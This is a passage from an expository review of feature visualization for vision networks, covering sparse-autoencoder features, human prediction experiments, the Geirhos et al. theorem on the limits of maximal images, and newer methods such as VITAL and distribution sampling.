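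The authors also construct directions deliberately, by adding neurons together. Adding a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics produces an image of a black-and-white mosaic. The authors compare this to arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The mosaic shows that one image can activate both neurons at once, but not that the network uses their sum for anything.

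They also made series of images that change gradually from one neuron's preferred pattern to another's. For two channels with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, each image maximizes

$$(1-t)\,a_1 + t\,a_2,$$

where $t$ rises from 0 to 1 along the series. Separate optimizations could easily place their objects in different parts of the frame. To line them up, the authors added a small alignment objective, which favors similar activations in lower layers, and built each image partly from values that all the images share. Some of the smoothness of the series therefore comes from the procedure, and one cannot take it as evidence that the network itself represents a gradual transition.

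These experiments did not show which directions to choose. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admit that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether such directions exist. They add that hundreds of directions interact in a real image, while an interpolation shows only a few.

### Visualizing the features of sparse autoencoders

In 2020, Olah and colleagues offered a reason why meaningful directions might not line up with neurons. In mixed4c they found a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, as long as the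 features that share neurons seldom occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such directions in the activations of a larger one. It approximates each list of activations $a$ as

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Its training favors solutions in which only a few features are active for any input. Since $f_i$ can be computed from the image, the optimization can maximize it just as it maximizes the activation of a channel.

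Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of GoogLeNet. One neuron in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each responded to one orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer active features, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was a flaw of the autoencoder. Gorton also found curve features for orientations that no single neuron covered.

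The images do not always become easier to read. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the 2017 article's channels 143 and 55. The feature visualizations were often very abstract, so Bozoukov needed photographs to interpret them. The visualizations and photographs agreed more often than not.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the class scores of ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The optimized image for one feature developed from noise into circles and then into objects with the texture of golf balls. Flovik also changed the network's weights to test whether such features affect its output. Weakening a "church" feature reduced the accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. This is stronger evidence about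 the feature's role than an image alone. But Flovik chose features that were dominant for one class, in a layer next to the class scores, so the test provides little evidence about features in the middle of a network.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) directly compared features with raw channels in the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. The visualization of one raw channel showed a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The visualization of an autoencoder feature showed colorful diagonal strokes from every random start. The dataset examples for that feature had no object or texture in common, only a diagonal composition that someone looking at the examples alone could easily have missed.

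Their comparison has weaknesses, though. The optimization collapsed into noise for both channels and features unless it began from a suitable image. They made this starting image by strengthening the same channel or feature while the model generated a picture, so the picture's content could have influenced the result. For the diagonal feature, however, the picture showed only a fairly uniform gray-beige pattern. The optimization also used different regularizers for channels and features, and the authors judged the images by eye.

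Directions may not be the right unit of analysis either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off, even though the direction stays the same. An image that maximizes a direction may therefore be a poor guide to the direction's effect at ordinary strength. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* calls the idea that each direction would be a single concept an initial hope, and argues that sparse autoencoders miss part of the structure.

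### The practice the article set

*Feature Visualization* gives the exact settings for its images, and Schubert's appendix shows every channel of GoogLeNet, so readers can see the channels that the authors did not select. The appendix does not rate how clear or accurate the images are. The code became Lucid, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mainly wrote. Google (2018) announced its release in March 2018 in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The release included notebooks that anyone could run in a browser without installing anything.

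Open code does not guarantee exact replication. Gorton used Lucent and found that its copy of GoogLeNet differed slightly from the original in one kind of layer. The differences significantly changed the network's behavior, and Gorton corrected them before running the experiments.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert built on the article in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which uses optimized images as labels for channels. For a given photograph, it shows the optimized image of each active channel, sorted by activation. A reader looking at a photograph of a Labrador then sees a floppy ear instead of a channel number. The paper prefers images to words because GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the ears' length, droopiness and surroundings. The labels are useful only if a channel means roughly the same thing in every photograph. To support this, the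 paper cites the 2017 checks: optimization without an image generator, photographs at many levels of activation, and the diversity term.

In the Circuits articles of 2020, the optimized image became one piece of evidence among several. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Besides optimized images and photographs, they use artificial drawings of curves, rotated photographs and three arguments based on the network's weights. For one of these three, they set the weights by hand to detect curves, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Some of these tests take a lot of work for complex features such as dog heads, but Olah and colleagues consider an optimized image together with photographs a strong argument by itself.

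Other researchers also name the article as their source. Gorton followed its method, and Fel and colleagues used it as the baseline for MACO. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, recommends the article and reuses many of its images.

Showing photographs beside optimized images is now common. The article probably helped to make this combination standard, though researchers used photographs to interpret units well before 2017. Citations alone cannot establish how far the article shaped wider practice. Flovik, for example, cites it for the optimization but uses a total variation penalty instead of Fourier coordinates, and credits the random transformations to other work.

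The method has also spread to neuroscience. Bladon and Bent used Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colors, which they trace to the 2017 article, to optimize images for a model that predicts brain activity. They did this for seven regions of the visual cortex, with five random starts for each. Across four successive regions, from the first visual area onward, the patterns became larger and more organized, as neuroscientists would expect. The images for a face-selective region contained eyes, noses and mouths. Those for a region that responds to scenes and buildings showed only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent declined to interpret as scenes. As in the 2017 article, they used no image generator. In the main figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face that their procedure had produced.

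## Tests with people, inside networks and in theory

The argument for optimized images is that they isolate what activates a channel. If so, someone who studies a channel's images should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. *Feature Visualization* does not test this, but later researchers did.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on channels in the middle of a network. They used GoogLeNet and made their optimized images with the 2017 method and its channel objective. In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated one channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. The participant also saw two photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and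 had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized reference images and 92% with photographs. Without references, they performed close to chance. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. The optimized images therefore gave people some information about the channels, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, gave them more.

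A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. When participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When they saw a single strongly activating image, they scored 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. Extra references helped more when they were photographs, plausibly because nine photographs of different scenes share fewer accidental features than two or three do.

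Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published examples are unusually clear. In the first experiment, they used some channels hand-picked as easy to interpret, mostly from the 2017 article's appendix, and others chosen at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for either optimized images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues conclude that selection matters little, but with ten participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the second experiment, they found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = 0.44).

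The design favored high scores because both photographs in each trial came from the extremes of the channel's range. Borowski and colleagues intended this to estimate the best possible performance, and they warn that people may do worse on less extreme images. Photographs may also have had an advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. The researchers reply that a test should use natural images because people mostly want to understand how networks respond to them.

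### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who has seen nine photographs of dogs on grass can match a tenth to them without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that tests this knowledge. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel, which they call a unit, and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

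Optimized images should do especially well here if they separate causes from things that merely accompany them. Zimmermann and colleagues recruited five groups of 50 people online and gave each group different references:

| References | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 68% |
| Photographs, photographs mixed with optimized images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch (three groups) | 66–67% |
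| None | 60% |

Every kind of reference was significantly better than none, but optimized images had no significant advantage over the others. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online groups, so carelessness probably does not explain the low scores. Simple rules that don't use the references did almost as well. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible scored 63%.

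The test is fairly coarse, since a large square can cover the cause and much of its surroundings. It would then be unlikely to reveal the benefit of an optimized image that shows precisely which detail matters. Even so, the result counts against the claim that optimized images help people understand causes better than photographs do. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the 2020 comparison online with some of the original channels, and people again did better with photographs.

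Each study tested one network and one method. Later researchers, including Fel and colleagues in their study of MACO, used the covering task on other networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that both the network and the type of visualization significantly predicted correct choices in the MACO study. The kind of unit also seems to matter. In their pilot study, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and people without any visualization did far better on class outputs than Zimmermann's participants did on channels. The two studies used different photographs and networks, but class outputs are probably easier to predict because people can look for the object. Success with class outputs is therefore weak evidence that a method helps with channels.

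### What an optimized image activates inside the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested networks rather than people. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs barely changes. Few users will encounter a network altered this way, so the paper's check on an unaltered GoogLeNet matters more for ordinary use.

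Geirhos and colleagues based the check on the idea that a good picture of a class should activate roughly the same parts of the network as photographs of that class. They used class outputs because researchers know what these should respond to. They chose ten classes at random, made ten images for each with the 2017 method, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. At each layer, they compared the activations from an optimized image with those from a photograph of the same class.

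Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the activations in each list from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Since any two images have something in common, the raw value is hard to interpret, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled it with two reference points:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}.$$

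Here $r$ is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class. The upper reference point, $r_{\text{same}}$, is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and the lower one, $r_{\text{different}}$, is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if $r_{\text{same}}$ were 0.40, $r_{\text{different}}$ were 0.20 and $r$ were 0.22, the similarity would be 0.1.

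The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an optimized image of a cat had about as little in common with photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizzas did. Two other measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

Some of the difference is expected, because photographs of airplanes share a blue sky as well as wings, and an optimized image is supposed to leave out the sky if the network does not rely on it. But in layers that respond to parts of the object, this should lower the similarity only somewhat, not to the level of an unrelated class. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences, because a layer stayed in the comparison even if its two reference points were only 0.01 apart.

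Another possible explanation is that optimized images look unusual. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues computed new reference points from two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still had far more in common with each other than optimized images had with ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Two unusual photographs may resemble each other without resembling ordinary ones, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimized images may be more unusual than anything in either collection.

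The check covers only class outputs, so it does not show how channel images would do. An image could also pass without being a good explanation. If a unit responds only to grass, and all cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but give the wrong impression that the unit responds to cows.

### What the maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to a perfect visualization, one that finds the exact images with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values. However a person uses this information to predict the activation for other images, there is a function with the same two images and values for which the prediction is wrong, on some image, by at least half the range between the lowest and highest activation. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half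 the range. The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions known to be monotonic, meaning that they only rise or only fall.

A case with a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 in place of an image shows why. Consider two functions:

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{10}.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ rise steadily from a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ to a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a perfect visualization would be identical for both. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.999. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by almost 0.5 in both cases, and any other guess is further from one of the two values. A viewer can't even tell from the visualization whether the value is closer to the minimum or the maximum, which is the subject of a second theorem in the paper.

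Knowing more about the function can remove the problem. If the slope never exceeds 1, for example, the only function that fits the two extremes is the straight line $f(x) = x$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that visualizations are fully reliable for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable, but a unit deep in a network is far more complicated. The theorem is no reason to prefer dataset examples to visualizations, because the same argument applies to both. Two functions can agree on the ten most activating photographs and differ on the rest.

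The theorem is compatible with the finding that people did better than chance. It concerns guarantees for every possible function and every input, so a single counterexample is enough to rule one out. Borowski and colleagues tested particular channels in a trained network, using photographs that activated them very strongly or very weakly. In the example, both $f$ and $g$ are higher at 0.95 than at 0.05. Someone who assumes that inputs near the maximum give higher values would choose correctly for both functions, even without knowing how they behave between those two points.

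The theorem also does not show how often training produces units that mislead people, and Geirhos and colleagues leave this open. They examined 84 GoogLeNet units from an earlier study that had measured how well people interpret each one. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of optimization (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001), which fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes. However, a second measure of simplicity showed no relation, and they call the evidence preliminary.

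They advise using feature visualizations to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with dataset examples and other methods. The experiments with people support this advice, because an image that raises the score from 60% to 68% can suggest what a channel responds to but can't confirm it.

### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, a 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, optimizes an image so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of looking for the highest activation. It usually uses 50 references. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For a channel, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

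Suppose a channel has four positions and its activations for the references, sorted and averaged, are 0, 0, 1 and 5. If the current image produces 2, 0, 3 and 1, its highest value should become 5, its second highest 1, and the other two 0, so the targets are 1, 0, 5 and 0. The average squared error is (1 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Reducing this error discourages images that repeat one motif everywhere, because only one position should be strongly active. For channels inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the chosen channel. Otherwise, grass that often appears behind birds could enter the image of a channel that detects beaks.

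Görgün and colleagues used ResNet50 to make three images for each ImageNet class and compared them with images from other methods. They also ran the images through CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

| Images | ResNet50 assigns the right class | FID (lower is better) | CLIP assigns the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% |
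| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% |
| ImageNet photographs | – | – | 69.11% |

The differences are very large, but the Fourier baseline may have been weak. Görgün and colleagues ran it with MACO's settings instead of the 2017 recipe. In a separate test on 90 neurons inside ResNet50, the baseline's images activated the neurons less on average than the 50 most activating photographs. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, report that optimized images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, and observed a large gap in a ResNet50 layer.

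In one study, 58 participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a class name, and how well images of inner neurons matched photographs that activate those neurons. They also described images in their own words without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks. On the description task, its median similarity between the descriptions and the true class was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO and for DeepInversion, another method that uses statistics of real images. This shows that people recognize what VITAL's images depict, but not that they can predict what the network will do. Comparing images with activating photographs also favors VITAL because it uses such photographs to make its images.

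A smaller study with 42 people used the covering task, which does test prediction. For inner neurons, participants chose correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. The study covered only nine such neurons. Görgün and colleagues do not report a comparison group that worked without visualizations, so it is unclear how much any of the images helped.

How much of the picture comes from the references is harder to judge. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding photographs of other classes to the references. With 20 such photographs, the share of images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, and the FID rose from 58.79 to 113.30. ResNet50 still assigned 99.93% of the images to the right class. The appearance of the images therefore depends heavily on the references, even when the network's classification hardly changes.

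Misleading correlations in the references can therefore enter the images, as they can in dataset search. The class images in the table were made without weighting by contribution. When Görgün and colleagues applied this weighting to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image mainly showed the cap and its coloring. Without it, the image showed the mushroom more fully, including parts that seem to matter less to the network. They describe a trade-off between how easily people can interpret an image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning.

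### Sampling many images instead of finding one maximum

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* objects to searching for a single best image because the most likely outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but almost every real sequence has about 60. Similarly, the image with the highest score may look nothing like the images that usually activate a feature.

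The 2026 paper proposes drawing many images from the distribution

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of an image $x$ among natural images, and $s(x)$ is the activation of the feature. The number $\beta \geq 0$ sets how strongly activation counts, and $Z(\beta)$ scales the total probability to 1. With $\beta = 0$, the samples are ordinary natural images. With $\beta = 1$, an activation that is 3 higher makes an image about 20 times as likely, and a noise pattern a million times rarer than a photograph would need an activation about 14 higher to become equally likely. Among all distributions with the same average activation, $q_\beta$ is the closest to $p$ as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

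Nobody knows $p(x)$ exactly, so the method approximates it with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, it also shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises $s(x)$. The researchers tested it on DINOv3, a recent vision model, with 100 random features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations.

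Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 according to how clearly the images shared a meaning, without knowing which method had produced them. The average human rating was 2.92 for the new method, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. Both AI models also rated the new method highest, and the raters' descriptions of its images were more alike. On two automatic measures of image quality, the new method scored 0.58 and 6.78, compared with 0.42 and 4.49 for MACO. DiffExplainer scored 0.33 and 6.75, nearly matching the new method on the second measure.

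The study had only four human raters and did not test whether clear images help people predict the feature's response, which they may not. The diffusion model could also add content of its own, as other learned priors can. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the model being visualized.

In principle, sampling could avoid the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved. Rearranging the formula gives

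$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z(\beta)\right),$$

so anyone who knew both distributions completely would know the activation for every possible image, up to a constant. The raters saw four images per feature, which is far too few to recover $q_\beta$.
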